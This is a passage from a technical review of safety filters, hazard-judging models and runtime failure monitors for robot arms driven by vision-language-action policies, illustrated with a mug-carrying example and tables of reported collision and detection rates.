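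KNOWS gets this information from the policy itself. While a VLA computes its commands, its *attention heads* assign each patch of the camera image a weight that determines how strongly it affects the result. In four trial attempts, one head put most of its weight on the object the arm was about to reach. KNOWS reads this head in 0.8 ms, takes the object with the most weight per unit of image area as the target, and treats everything else as an obstacle. If no object clearly has the most weight per unit of area, it treats the whole scene as obstacles.

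The researchers added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO. For comparison, they tested a simple filter that, much like AEGIS, never updated the obstacle's position, though it received the correct obstacle from the simulator at the start. The table shows averages over the four groups of tasks.

| Filter | Collisions, fixed obstacles | Safe successes, fixed obstacles | Collisions, moving obstacles | Safe successes, moving obstacles |
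|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 15.8% | 76.3% | 21.4% |
| Position set at the start | 20.8% | 59.4% | 70.8% | 25.5% |
| KNOWS | 27.4% | 56.8% | 26.9% | 55.8% |

With moving obstacles, the filter that never updated their positions was hardly better than no filter. KNOWS did about as well as it did with fixed obstacles, strong evidence that current positions matter more than a perfect choice of obstacle at the start. With fixed obstacles, KNOWS was slightly worse than the simpler filter, but on the longest tasks with an obstacle in the arm's path, it collided in 39.5% of attempts, compared with 14.0% for the simpler filter.

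KNOWS adds 49 ms of computing per step, which barely fits into the 50 ms between commands. These collision rates are not directly comparable with the AEGIS figures because they count contact with any object except the target, while the SafeLIBERO software counts movement of the designated obstacle.

### Protecting more than the gripper

AEGIS and KNOWS protect only the gripper, so the forearm can still sweep the glass off the shelf. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) extends AEGIS with five ellipsoids that cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. Each ellipsoid adds one condition to the same optimization, which takes about 2 ms. The program still detects the hazard only once, but then tracks points in the camera image and updates the hazard's position every fifth step.

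Agarwal and Raghunathan tested this filter in simulation with one stationary condition and five kinds of motion, such as a small circle or a 300 mm slide, at 50 mm/s. They counted a collision whenever the hazard moved more than 1 mm from where it should have been, so the count includes very light disturbances and cases in which the robot did not touch the hazard. The "robot contact" column includes only collisions in which the robot touched the hazard. OSCBF is an existing filter that acts on motor torques and models the arm as a set of spheres.

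| Filter | Collision | Robot contact | Task completed | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.62% | 53.85% | 62.93% | 29.35% |
| OSCBF | 48.96% | 31.86% | 65.17% | 41.88% |
| AEGIS | 35.74% | 23.61% | 62.55% | 44.90% |
| Multi-link filter | 27.27% | 13.17% | 61.38% | 50.43% |

The multi-link filter had significantly fewer collisions than AEGIS, but its lead in collision-free completions was not statistically significant. OSCBF's result depends heavily on how the program models the hazard. In the 300 mm slide condition, replacing the hazard's ellipsoid with a larger sphere reduced OSCBF's collision rate from 31.73% to 25.80%, close to the multi-link filter's 22.44%.

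A separate test with fixed hazards isolates the effect of the extra ellipsoids. The share of attempts with a collision fell from 31.31% when the filter protected only the gripper to 25.19% when it also protected the wrist and forearm. But the filter often prevents a collision without the robot completing the task. The share of attempts that avoided the hazard but failed the task rose from 1.50% without a filter to 21.94% with the multi-link version. In the mug example, the arm would usually leave the glass intact but have to try again.

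Agarwal and Raghunathan also ran four placement tasks on a small real arm, an SO-101, while a bottle or box blocked the way. The arm touched the hazard in 11 of 16 attempts without the filter and in 3 of 16 with it. It completed the placement 13 times without the filter and 11 times with it. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small, and a person moved the hazard by hand, so the conditions can't have been identical.

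### Why the theorem does not cover the real robot

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never hits the obstacle under AEGIS, yet 22% of attempts in their tests had a collision. The theorem assumes that the vision system has found the right object and that the ellipsoids fully enclose both the obstacle and the gripper. But AEGIS discards the farthest 20% of measured points to remove noise, which can make the ellipsoid too small. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests with fixed hazards, the center of the estimated ellipsoid was typically about 2 cm off. The vision-language model also named the wrong object in six of 624 attempts, and the filter then tried to avoid that object instead of the hazard.

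Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to such perception errors, but Agarwal and Raghunathan's results suggest that these errors are only part of the explanation. In the 300 mm slide condition, the multi-link filter had collisions in 22.44% of attempts when it used camera data, and still had them in 18.43% when it received the hazard's exact shape and motion from the simulator.

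The hazard's position is also out of date much of the time. At 50 mm/s, a hazard moves 12.5 mm between two updates of the multi-link filter, and the barrier condition does not allow for this movement. When the filter kept the position from the start of the attempt, the collision rate in the same condition was 30.29%. Running the full detector again at regular intervals lowered the rate only to 30.13%, because the program rejected any new position more than 50 mm from the last one, including many correct detections. The point tracker assumes that the hazard stays at the same height, so if a person lifts the glass off the shelf, the ellipsoid will be in the wrong place.

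Even five ellipsoids leave the elbow, the upper arm and any carried object unprotected. For the mug task, an engineer would have to enlarge the gripper's ellipsoid to enclose the mug. To protect the forearm, the filter has to predict how the joints will move in response to a gripper command. This prediction can be wrong because an arm with seven joints can move its elbow while holding its gripper in place, and the controller may choose a different joint motion from the one the filter assumed.

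Finally, there may be no safe command. Suppose a hand approaches the gripper from the right, and its barrier condition requires the gripper to move left at 0.15 m/s or faster. If the glass is on the left and its condition allows at most 0.10 m/s in that direction, no command satisfies both. Motor limits can cause the same conflict, as Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. They derive tests to determine in advance where a solution exists, but these apply only to linear systems, and a jointed arm is nonlinear.

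When the optimization has no solution, the multi-link filter records the event and executes the policy's original command. It therefore stops protecting against the hazard when the conditions are hardest to meet, so Agarwal and Raghunathan describe the reduction in collisions as an empirical result, not a guarantee. In the same situation, KNOWS commands zero motion, which is a better default for an arm bolted to a counter. For the mug task, the safest fallback would be the last fail-safe trajectory that passed the reachable-set check.

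## Predicting harms that are hard to write as distances

The safety filters described so far mostly rely on distances, but some harms are hard to express that way. If the mug is full of coffee, the coffee can slosh over the rim even when the mug is far from the glass. Whether it spills depends on how full the mug is, how sharply the arm turns and how the liquid is already moving. Carrying the coffee over an open laptop is therefore risky even if the arm stays far from the keyboard. An arm can also topple a stack of plates by pulling at the wrong one, or tear a paper bag by lifting it too fast.

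A camera can show most of these harms after they happen, but a filter has to predict them while the robot can still avoid them.

### A safety filter that works on images

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built such a filter for a robot arm that lifts an open bag of candy. They call it a *latent safety filter* because it works on a latent state z, the compressed description that a world model computes from camera images and the robot's own readings. They built and used it in four steps:

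1. They trained a world model on 1,300 recordings of the arm and the bag. In 1,000 of these the arm moved at random, in 150 it picked up the bag without spilling, and in 150 it spilled. The model learned to predict the next z for any command.
2. They labeled the images that showed spilled candy and trained a classifier on them. Its score ℓ(z) is positive for a safe state and negative for a failure.
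3. They trained another network to estimate a safety value V(z), which is negative if the robot will fail whatever it does next.
4. While the robot works, the world model predicts the result of each command before the arm executes it. If the predicted state has a value of 0.3 or less, a safety policy takes over and chooses the command it expects to lead to the highest value.

The safety value follows this equation:

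V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(z′)] }

Here z′ is the state that the world model predicts after command a, and E is the average over its possible predictions. The value of a state is the lower of the classifier's score now and the best value the robot can still reach with its next command. Suppose the arm has just yanked up the closed end of the bag. No candy has fallen yet, so the classifier scores the state +0.8. But if even the best next command leads to a value of −0.1, the current state's value is already −0.1.

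This is the Hamilton-Jacobi value from the gripper example, with the classifier's score instead of a distance margin and the world model instead of equations of motion. The latent state for the candy task contains almost 100,000 numbers, far too many for a grid. The network therefore learns V by trial and error on sequences that the world model predicts, so the robot doesn't have to spill any more candy.

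To make the training converge, Nakamura and colleagues use a discounted version, with β between 0 and 1:

V(z) = (1 − β) ℓ(z) + β min { ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(z′)] }

Discounting gives extra weight to how safe the state looks now, so the value can be positive even when a failure is coming. With β = 0.8, the value in the yanking example becomes 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.1) = +0.08, although the spill is inevitable. This is one reason to override the policy at a threshold above zero.

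A simulated task shows that the value can indicate a failure earlier than the classifier. A robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones, which it was allowed to touch and tilt but not knock over. In one recorded failure, the classifier reacted only at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. The value was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 attempts, a red block fell in 20% with the filter, compared with 36% without it, and all the remaining attempts succeeded.

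For the test on the real arm, the researchers deliberately trained a bad policy on 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so nothing fell out. Without the filter, this policy spilled candy from an open bag in 11 of 15 attempts, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, and three of those spills were a single piece. If the filter made no difference, a gap this large would occur in only about 3% of such comparisons, so the filter probably does help. A well-trained policy spilled one piece in 15 attempts both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

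The filter also prevented spills with bags of other colors and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer than the Skittles bags in the training data. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the world model represented the new bags as similar to the old ones but predicted their motion wrongly. A kitchen robot could make the same mistake with a mug that looks like those in its training data but is fuller than any of them.

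### When the world model predicts wrongly

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example of such an error. They trained a world model on images of a simulated car that never entered a forbidden region. When they used the model to predict a drive into that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe place outside it. A latent safety filter that relied on this prediction would let the car enter the region.

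Their filter, UNISafe, also treats an unreliable prediction as a failure. Several networks, trained from different starting points, each predict the next latent state as a probability distribution. If they have seen many similar cases, their predictions should agree. The uncertainty u measures their disagreement:

u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each predicted distribution)

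H is a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, the two terms are equal and u is zero, because the outcome is random but the networks agree about it. If each network confidently predicts something different, u is large. The filter then replaces the classifier's score with

min { ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive scaling factor and ε is the highest acceptable uncertainty. The score becomes negative if the robot is failing or if u exceeds ε, and the rest of the method stays the same. The safety policy therefore learns to avoid both known failures and situations that the model cannot predict.

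Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε by conformal prediction. They compute one score per recording and apply the conformal rule across recordings, because consecutive steps within a recording are not exchangeable. They calibrate only on familiar motions, so the threshold limits false alarms but not missed hazards.

They tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, with 1,000 starting positions:

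| Filter | Failed | Safe success | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% |
| Latent safety filter | 30% | 68% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| UNISafe without separating randomness from disagreement | 18% | 54% | 28% |

Without the separation, the filter prevents slightly more failures but leaves over a quarter of the attempts unfinished (last row). The researchers also replayed 50 command sequences that had brought down the tower on a real arm playing Jenga, and UNISafe had a lower failure rate than the earlier filter.

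One failure in five is still a lot. The networks learn from the same recordings, so their predictions about a stiffer bag can agree and still be wrong.

### Setting the constraint with an image or a sentence

These filters avoid the harms their classifier has learned. If the owner now wants the arm to keep crumbs off one part of the counter, someone has to label new images and retrain the filter. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply an image of the unwanted result instead.

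AnySafe compares the latent state of the image showing the forbidden result with the robot's predicted states. Comparing the raw latent states worked poorly, so another network first extracts the features that matter for the constraint. During training, the program picks random images from the world model's data and treats each as the forbidden result, so the learned safety value works with many constraints.

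Conformal prediction sets a threshold for how similar two states must be to count as the same failure. It is calibrated on pairs of states that people consider similar, so it limits how many of those pairs the comparison misses. This guarantee covers only the comparison, not the learned value used to decide when to override the policy.

In the hardware test, an arm swept small objects across a table with a brush. Agrawal and colleagues recorded 30 sweeps that deliberately pushed the objects close to a forbidden region, then replayed them with the filter on. The objects came closer than the set limit in less than 2% of the recorded states. This shows that the filter can stop such motions, but not how much it would help an ordinary policy. AnySafe also recognized a forbidden region between two others, which three separate filters for fixed regions all missed.

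AnySafe has so far worked only with constraint images from the world model's training data. In the sweeping task, the researchers also defined similarity by the objects' positions in the image. The user no longer had to write down a distance, but the training labels were still based on one, so a harm such as spilled coffee would need different labels.

A constraint is even easier to supply as a sentence than as an image. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a single filter that accepts constraints such as "avoid the wine bottle". The vision-language part of π0.5 combines the camera images, the sentence and the robot's readings into one latent state, which a network uses to estimate the safety value of each command. If the value is too low, the filter tries random variations of the command and picks the one closest to the original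 that passes.

The tests were in simulation, with 50 scenes per task. In one task the arm moved a block to a goal, and in the other it wiped dirt off a table. The unfiltered controller ignored the constraint.

| Filter | Collisions, moving a block | Block at goal | Collisions, wiping | Dirt wiped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 100% | 84% | 62% |
| Language filter, camera images | 46% | 40% | 72% | 6% |
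| Language filter, exact positions | 46% | 60% | 48% | 9% |
| Separate filter for each object, camera images | 56% | 54% | 58% | 6% |

When the language filter worked from camera images, it prevented a substantial share of the collisions in the first task, but the arm completed the task much less often. In the wiping task, the arm had only six fewer collisions in 50 attempts and almost stopped cleaning. Poor vision explains only part of this, because the arm still collided in nearly half of the attempts when the filter received the objects' exact positions from the simulator.

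The filter did distinguish between objects. In a separate test with block-moving scenes, the arm touched the forbidden object in 26% of attempts and a harmless one in 74%. With objects new to the filter, collisions with the forbidden object rose to 52%.

The user writes the constraint as a sentence, but this filter also learned from a measured distance between the arm and the named object. Tabbara and colleagues considered having a vision-language model label failures instead, which would allow constraints such as "don't spill", but found that current models miss too many of them.

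### Asking a vision-language model whether an action is dangerous

Eleven models were tested on 500 pairs of simulated camera views, half of which showed a failure, meaning that the robot had disturbed an object it was supposed to avoid. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 did best overall, with a balanced accuracy of 75.8%. It correctly classified 95.2% of the safe states but only 56.4% of the failures. Five of the models classified almost everything as safe. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected 85.6% of the failures, but it also misclassified almost two-thirds of the safe states as failures.

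The test did not include Gemini Robotics ER 2, a newer model from July 2026. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports significant gains in following safety instructions and on a benchmark about human proximity. It also describes a success detector that uses video instead of single images to catch spills and slips. Video should help especially with spills, because a single image may not show whether the liquid is moving.

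A model can spot a disturbed object through perception, but it also needs common sense to know that a soft toy doesn't belong on a hot stove. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the ASIMOV benchmark to test this kind of knowledge. The model reads a description of a situation, often with an image, and judges whether an instruction is undesirable. In one example, a recycling robot must decide whether to ignore a curious child and crush the trash with its gripper.

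The researchers used hospital injury reports and ordinary scenes from homes and offices. A model proposed a hazard for each ordinary scene, such as a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator added it. People voted on the correct answers for part of the test set. The answer often depends on the robot's job. For example, picking up a chainsaw may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a butler.

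The best score in the original tests, in March 2025, was 84.3% agreement with the human answers, by a model with written safety rules in its prompt. Newer models may do much better, and the benchmark has also changed. ASIMOV-2.0 added videos and questions about physical constraints. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests how a model coordinates safety measures and resolves uncertainty as an agent.

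A guardrail has to connect its judgment to the robot's actions, because recognizing a dangerous instruction does not by itself stop the robot. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guardrail for robots that plan with a vision-language model, in steps such as "turn on the microwave". Before each step, a second model lists the visible objects and their properties, retrieves similar cases from a memory and writes short Python conditions. One condition might be that the robot is not holding a knife. A program runs the conditions and blocks the step if it finds a hazard.

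A second check uses the recent history of actions. It can require one action before another, such as removing a fork before turning on the microwave, or a follow-up within a certain number of steps, such as turning off the stove after turning it on. If a required action is missing, the guardrail inserts it into the plan.

In simulated homes, three planning agents carried out 84.11% of dangerous instructions on average without the guardrail and 4.78% with it. Their success on safe instructions fell from 96.22% to 89.00%. ThinkSafe, an earlier guardrail, let through 7.56% of the dangerous instructions but reduced success on safe ones to 24.11%. Some of the dangerous instructions explicitly ask for a harmful act, such as pouring water on a laptop, and are probably easier to catch than ordinary requests in a dangerous scene.

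Hazards that develop over several steps were much harder. The share of safe plans rose from 10% to 36.67%, so almost two-thirds of the plans still broke a safety requirement or failed for another reason. The evidence from real hardware is limited to two cases, in which the guardrail stopped an arm from swinging a knife and from dropping a wooden cube on a figure of a person.

In the mug example, a guardrail of this kind could reject a plan to pour coffee near the laptop. But it approves whole steps, so it would not detect the arm turning fast enough to spill the coffee during an approved step. A latent safety filter checks each command, so it could detect this if its training data included such spills.

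### Testing a policy in generated video

An engineer can also look for dangerous behavior before the policy controls a real arm. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) turns Google's video generator Veo 2 into a world model for a two-armed robot. The simulation starts from one image per camera. The policy chooses its movements, the model generates the images that follow, and this repeats for eight seconds. A person then judges whether the attempt succeeded.

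The researchers compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy. The video model ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. They then used an image editor to add new backgrounds, distracting toys and unfamiliar objects to the starting images, and rebuilt the edited scenes in the real world. For their best policy, the model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would reduce success the most and distracting toys the least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates across these conditions was 0.86.

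The same method can create scenes that would be too risky to set up physically. The team looked for cases where the danger depends on how the robot moves, because a separate program can refuse an openly harmful request without any video. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand next to the block. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on scissors lying on the keyboard. The real robot behaved the same way when the researchers rebuilt these scenes with props. These examples show that the method can find real hazards, but not how many it misses.

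A generated success is useful evidence only if the real attempt would also have succeeded. Wan and colleagues call this *outcome preservation*. The person watching the video therefore has to judge both whether the policy did the task and whether the video shows what would really have happened. In one of Choromanski and colleagues' videos, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. If a mug stayed upright only because the model got the contact wrong, the video would make the policy look better than it is.

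Matching success rates do not establish outcome preservation, because the successes may come from different attempts. Suppose an engineer runs the same 100 attempts in video and on the real arm, and each gives 60 successes. If only 40 attempts succeed in both, then 20 predicted successes are real failures and 20 predicted failures are real successes. A predicted success is then correct only two-thirds of the time, hardly better than the 60% expected without the video. The engineer should therefore compare outcomes attempt by attempt, starting the video and the arm from the same scene each time.

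A model that underestimates every policy's success rate, as Veo did, can still help to choose between two versions of a policy. But its predictions should not be the only basis for allowing the arm to carry hot coffee past a person. Veo also has trouble with small objects and close contact, both of which matter when the gripper holds a mug by its handle. An eight-second video may also end before the mug reaches the shelf, in which case it can't show whether the mug stays there.

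## Detecting failure before the attempt ends

Suppose the mug slips halfway out of the gripper as the arm lifts it. The arm is far from the glass and nobody is nearby, so the motion breaks no distance limit, and the policy keeps moving the arm toward the shelf. A *failure monitor* is a program that watches an attempt and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. It also covers harmless failures, such as when the arm misses the mug and moves an empty gripper to the shelf.

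Most monitors compute a failure score several times per second and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. The detection rate is the share of failed attempts with an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful attempts with an alarm at any point. Many papers also report *ROC-AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen failed attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives 0.5. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it doesn't show how often the alarm would go off.

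### What a monitor can measure

The signal that needs the least computation comes from inside the policy. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) takes the numbers that a VLA computes in its last layer, just before turning them into commands, and passes them to a small network that outputs the failure score. This takes less than 1 ms. The network is trained on rollouts that are each labeled only as a success or a failure, so nobody has to mark when an attempt went wrong.

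On a real arm with 13 tasks, the monitor's ROC-AUC was 0.87 for tasks in the training data but only 0.64 for new ones. In simulation the drop was much smaller, from 0.81 to 0.78. For one policy, the monitor flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. Hardly anything can have gone wrong by then, so the score probably reflects how difficult the starting scene is, which is a useful warning but different from detecting a slip.

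Tests of this kind can easily overstate how well a monitor detects failure. LIBERO stops successful attempts early, so failed ones last longer, and a monitor that only counted seconds could look perfect. Gu and colleagues therefore compared scores at the same point in every attempt at a task.

Another signal is disagreement between successive action chunks. Suppose the policy outputs 16 commands and the arm carries out eight before the next chunk arrives. The last eight commands of the old chunk then cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. If the old chunk passes the glass on the left and the new one on the right, the policy may be behaving erratically. But a policy that could take either route will sometimes switch by chance. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) therefore draws many samples of each chunk, compares the two distributions,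 and adds up the differences over the attempt.

Comparing chunks misses a policy that confidently puts the mug on the wrong shelf. Sentinel therefore also sends a video of the attempt so far to a vision-language model, along with the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. It flags a failure if either part raises an alarm. In a simulated task where two robots had to cover an object, comparing chunks detected 12% of failures. The full monitor detected 88%, with false alarms in 11% of successful attempts. On a real robot that pushed a chair, it detected all 10 failures, on average 9.6 seconds into the attempt, and raised one false alarm in 10 successes.

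Both parts take time. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, so the video check suits only failures that are not urgent, though newer models may be faster. Sampling extra chunks slows down a large policy. Gu and colleagues found that taking ten samples instead of one made π0 about 1.5 times slower and a variant, π0-FAST, 2.2 times slower.

A monitor can also measure how unfamiliar the camera images are, but a robot can succeed even when they are unfamiliar. When Agia and colleagues changed the size of a box that the robots had to close, three monitors of this type raised a false alarm in every successful attempt. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, which raises an alarm only if the images are unfamiliar and the policy is also uncertain about its actions.

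FIPER uses two networks to measure how unfamiliar an image is. One has random, fixed weights, and the other learns to reproduce its output on images from successful rollouts. Their outputs agree on similar images and differ on unfamiliar ones. FIPER also samples many action chunks and computes their *entropy*, a measure of how evenly they spread over the possible commands. Variance would be misleading here. If half the samples pass the glass on the left and half on the right, the variance is high, but the entropy is fairly low because there are only two clear options. FIPER sums both scores over a short window so that one odd image does not set off the alarm. In five simulated and real environments, it predicted failures earlier and more accurately than the monitors it was compared with.

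Requiring both signals misses cases where the policy is confidently wrong, because its entropy stays low and no alarm is raised. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing what happens with what should have happened. If the arm lifts a mug it holds firmly, the mug should rise with the gripper. If the mug slips, the camera images no longer match that expectation, but the remaining commands are still those for a firmly held mug. CheckVLA's world model predicts features of the next few images from the commands under way, and each new image restarts the prediction so that errors don't build up. A small network then detects whether a mismatch persists, since a brief one may only mean that something blocked the camera.

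In simulated household tasks with added disturbances, CheckVLA detected 77.9% of the problems early enough for a repair and intervened unnecessarily in 4.8% of successful attempts. With a world model that ignored the commands, timely detection fell to 48.6%. The best of four signals from the policy itself reached 68.6%.

Another test, without added disturbances, compared the mismatch with the policy's uncertainty. In a quarter of the attempts, uncertainty was low but the mismatch was high, and those attempts accounted for 48.4% of all failures. This is good evidence that uncertainty alone is a poor guide to failure. But another 25.2% of the failures occurred in attempts where both signals were low, so neither would have given a warning.

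*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a world model that takes the commands into account. Instead of computing a mismatch, it passes the sequence of predictions to a network that learns which sequences end in failure. The history matters because a mug on the counter is normal before the grasp but a bad sign after the lift. On real robots, the full version reached a ROC-AUC of 0.87 to 0.93 in three of four settings, while a version that judged each moment separately scored 0.50 to 0.59, which is close to guessing.

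Foresight's balanced accuracy was 0.94 on LIBERO's long tasks. On simulated household tasks that averaged more than 8,500 steps, it was 0.78, compared with 0.64 for the best earlier monitor. These figures are slightly optimistic because Zhang and colleagues reported each monitor's result at its best alarm setting. They also counted an alarm at any point in the attempt, so the figures don't measure how early the alarms came.

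### Setting the alarm threshold

Suppose the arm has placed the mug successfully 50 times while a monitor recorded its scores. The engineer takes the highest score from each attempt and sorts the 50 numbers. For a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, the conformal rule gives the position (50 + 1) × 0.9 = 45.9, rounded up to 46, so the threshold is the 46th smallest number. The next successful attempt's highest score can fall in any of 51 places among the sorted numbers. Five of those places are above the threshold, so the probability of a false alarm is 5/51, or 9.8%.

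The highest score is the right one to use because the alarm goes off if any score exceeds the threshold. Using it also gives each attempt a single score, as the conformal rule requires.

The 50 attempts have to come from the policy itself. When Agia and colleagues used the human demonstrations instead, false alarms rose significantly, because a policy ends up in slightly different states than the human demonstrator. They also removed successful attempts with jerky or damaging motion, which would have led the monitor to treat such motion as normal.

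The 9.8% is an average, and the true rate for a particular set of 50 attempts could easily be 6% or 14%. With fewer attempts, the guarantee can disappear. The threshold for the chair task was the 95th percentile of just 10 attempts, but a 5% guarantee requires at least 19.

A single threshold also treats every stage of the task alike. Scores are often low while the arm approaches the mug and higher during the grasp, so a threshold high enough for the grasp may miss a problem during the approach. CheckVLA, FIPER, SAFE and Foresight therefore use a threshold that changes over time. In CheckVLA's version, the engineer first uses one group of successful attempts to compute the mean score μ(t) and the spread σ(t) at each time t. For each attempt in a second group, the program finds the largest value of

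(score(t) − μ(t)) / σ(t)

and the conformal rule picks a value q from these numbers, just as it picked the 46th score above. The threshold is then

δ(t) = μ(t) + q × σ(t)

Suppose q is 2.5. During the approach, a mean score of 0.10 with a spread of 0.02 gives a threshold of 0.15. During the grasp, a mean of 0.30 with a spread of 0.08 gives a threshold of 0.50. A score of 0.25 therefore sets off the alarm during the approach but not during the grasp. The false-alarm bound still covers the whole attempt.

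This works only if attempts follow roughly the same schedule. If the arm brakes for three seconds because somebody reached in, it will start the grasp while the threshold is set for a different stage, and the monitor may raise a false alarm. The successful attempts used for calibration should include such interruptions.

### A quiet alarm is not a reliable one

Because the threshold comes only from successful attempts, it limits false alarms in attempts of the same kind but does not guarantee that the monitor will catch any failures. Liu and colleagues similarly say that CheckVLA's guarantee covers only an unnecessary first intervention in an otherwise successful attempt. It does not cover missed failures, repeated interventions, safety after a repair, or changed conditions.

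Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose the arm succeeds in 95 of 100 attempts, and the monitor detects 80% of failures but also raises false alarms in 10% of successes. The monitor will raise about four correct alarms and nine or ten false ones.

A score can also separate failures very well in hindsight and still produce noisy warnings. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut a policy's success from 57 to 17 attempts out of 100. They then trained a simple classifier on the policy's activations to recognize the last steps before a failure. Within failed attempts, it ranked those steps above earlier ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.972. But with unaltered images, it raised an average of 3.32 warnings per attempt.

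Part of the reason is the threshold, which is the 95th percentile of the scores from individual steps. An attempt lasts hundreds of steps, so some scores will nearly always exceed it. Basing the threshold on the highest score from each attempt avoids this problem, though it would probably also miss more failures. Some of the warnings may have been justified, since the policy failed in 43 of 100 attempts even with unaltered images. The 0.972 is also inflated, because training and testing used the same tasks and starting positions.

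The classifier did much worse when Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, with ROC-AUC falling to 0.689. Changing colors caused no failures, so that test could not show whether the classifier would detect them. SAFE's drop to 0.64 on the real arm happened on tasks with new instructions and often new objects. Its false-alarm rate also exceeded the target in three of five sets of tests because the threshold came from familiar tasks.

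After a change such as a new lamp over the counter or a different set of mugs, the engineer can restore the bound on false alarms by collecting new successful attempts and recomputing the threshold. To test whether the monitor still detects failures, the engineer also needs new failed attempts, real or staged.

### Predicting whether a written limit will hold

A monitor can also use the limits the engineer has already written in temporal logic. Wan and colleagues describe *predictive runtime verification*, which computes the satisfaction margin for a predicted motion and uses conformal prediction to account for the predictor's errors.

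Suppose the forearm must stay at least 5 cm from the glass. One second into each of 50 earlier attempts, a program predicted the rest of the motion and the resulting margin above 5 cm. The engineer records how much each prediction overestimated the true margin, and the 46th smallest overestimate is 3 cm. In a new attempt, the program predicts that the forearm will pass 9 cm from the glass, a margin of 4 cm. Subtracting 3 cm leaves 1 cm, so the attempt can continue. If the predicted margin were 2 cm, the corrected margin would be −1 cm, and the monitor would raise an alarm before the arm got near the glass.

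Unlike the threshold on successful attempts, this calculation limits missed violations. At most 10% of attempts will break the rule without an alarm, provided new attempts resemble the old ones. Because that is 10% of all attempts, if the arm breaks the rule in only 5% of them, the bound would hold even if the monitor missed every violation. A 1% bound would be more useful, but it requires at least 99 earlier attempts.

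The bound also applies only to a single check at a fixed time. A program that repeats the prediction throughout the attempt should record the largest overestimate from each earlier attempt. This makes the correction larger and causes more false alarms. The same method works for a deadline such as "the mug is eventually on the shelf within 60 seconds", where an alarm means the arm will probably be too late.

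### Whether the policy can still succeed

Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, train a network to estimate whether the policy can still finish the task from its current state. Their immediate score h combines whether the camera has the object in view, whether the image resembles the training images, and whether the gripper is in a good position to grasp. A network adjusts the weights during the attempt, because the gripper unavoidably hides the object at the moment of grasping. The long-term value is the lowest score still to come:

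Q(s, a) = min { h(s, a), γ × Q(s′, π(s′)) }

Here, s is the current state, a the proposed command, s′ the next state, π(s′) the command the policy would choose there, and γ a discount factor. If the gripper is well placed now (h = 0.4) but the policy's approach will lower h to −0.2, then Q is about −0.2 and the alarm goes off early.

The equation resembles the one for latent safety filters, but it assumes that the robot will follow its policy's commands from now on rather than the best possible ones. A negative Q therefore means that the policy will probably fail, though other commands might still avoid failure. TAIL-Safe searches for such a command by changing the current one in small steps in the direction that raises Q fastest, and halts the robot if Q is still negative after ten steps.

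Training Q takes many failures, which would be risky to collect on a real arm. Ahmed and Begum built a visual copy of the scene from 100 photos in about 20 minutes. They ran about 500 attempts per task in this copy, and about 40% failed. In tests on one task, the alarm came about 410 ms before the failure. The network wrongly accepted 0.84% of unsafe states and wrongly rejected 1.58% of safe ones. On the real arm, success rose from 20–25% to 100% across two tasks, with 50 attempts per condition on each task.

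That is a large improvement, but it was measured only with objects at most 5 cm and 30° from their positions in the demonstrations. Outside that range, the estimate becomes unreliable. The copy of the scene also reproduces contact poorly. It predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality.

### Responding to an alarm

An alarm helps only if the robot has a suitable response and enough time to carry it out. For the mug, the options might look like this:

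| Response | When it fits | When it is too late | Its own risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replan the rest of the motion | The gripper holds the mug but is off course | The mug falls before the new commands are ready | The new motion may be worse than the old one |
| Retry from an earlier step | The gripper missed the mug and nothing else moved | The mug has tipped over or spilled | The arm passes the glass again |
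| Stop | The cause is unclear or a person is close | The mug is already sliding off the shelf | A mug half on the edge may fall, and the arm blocks the shelf |
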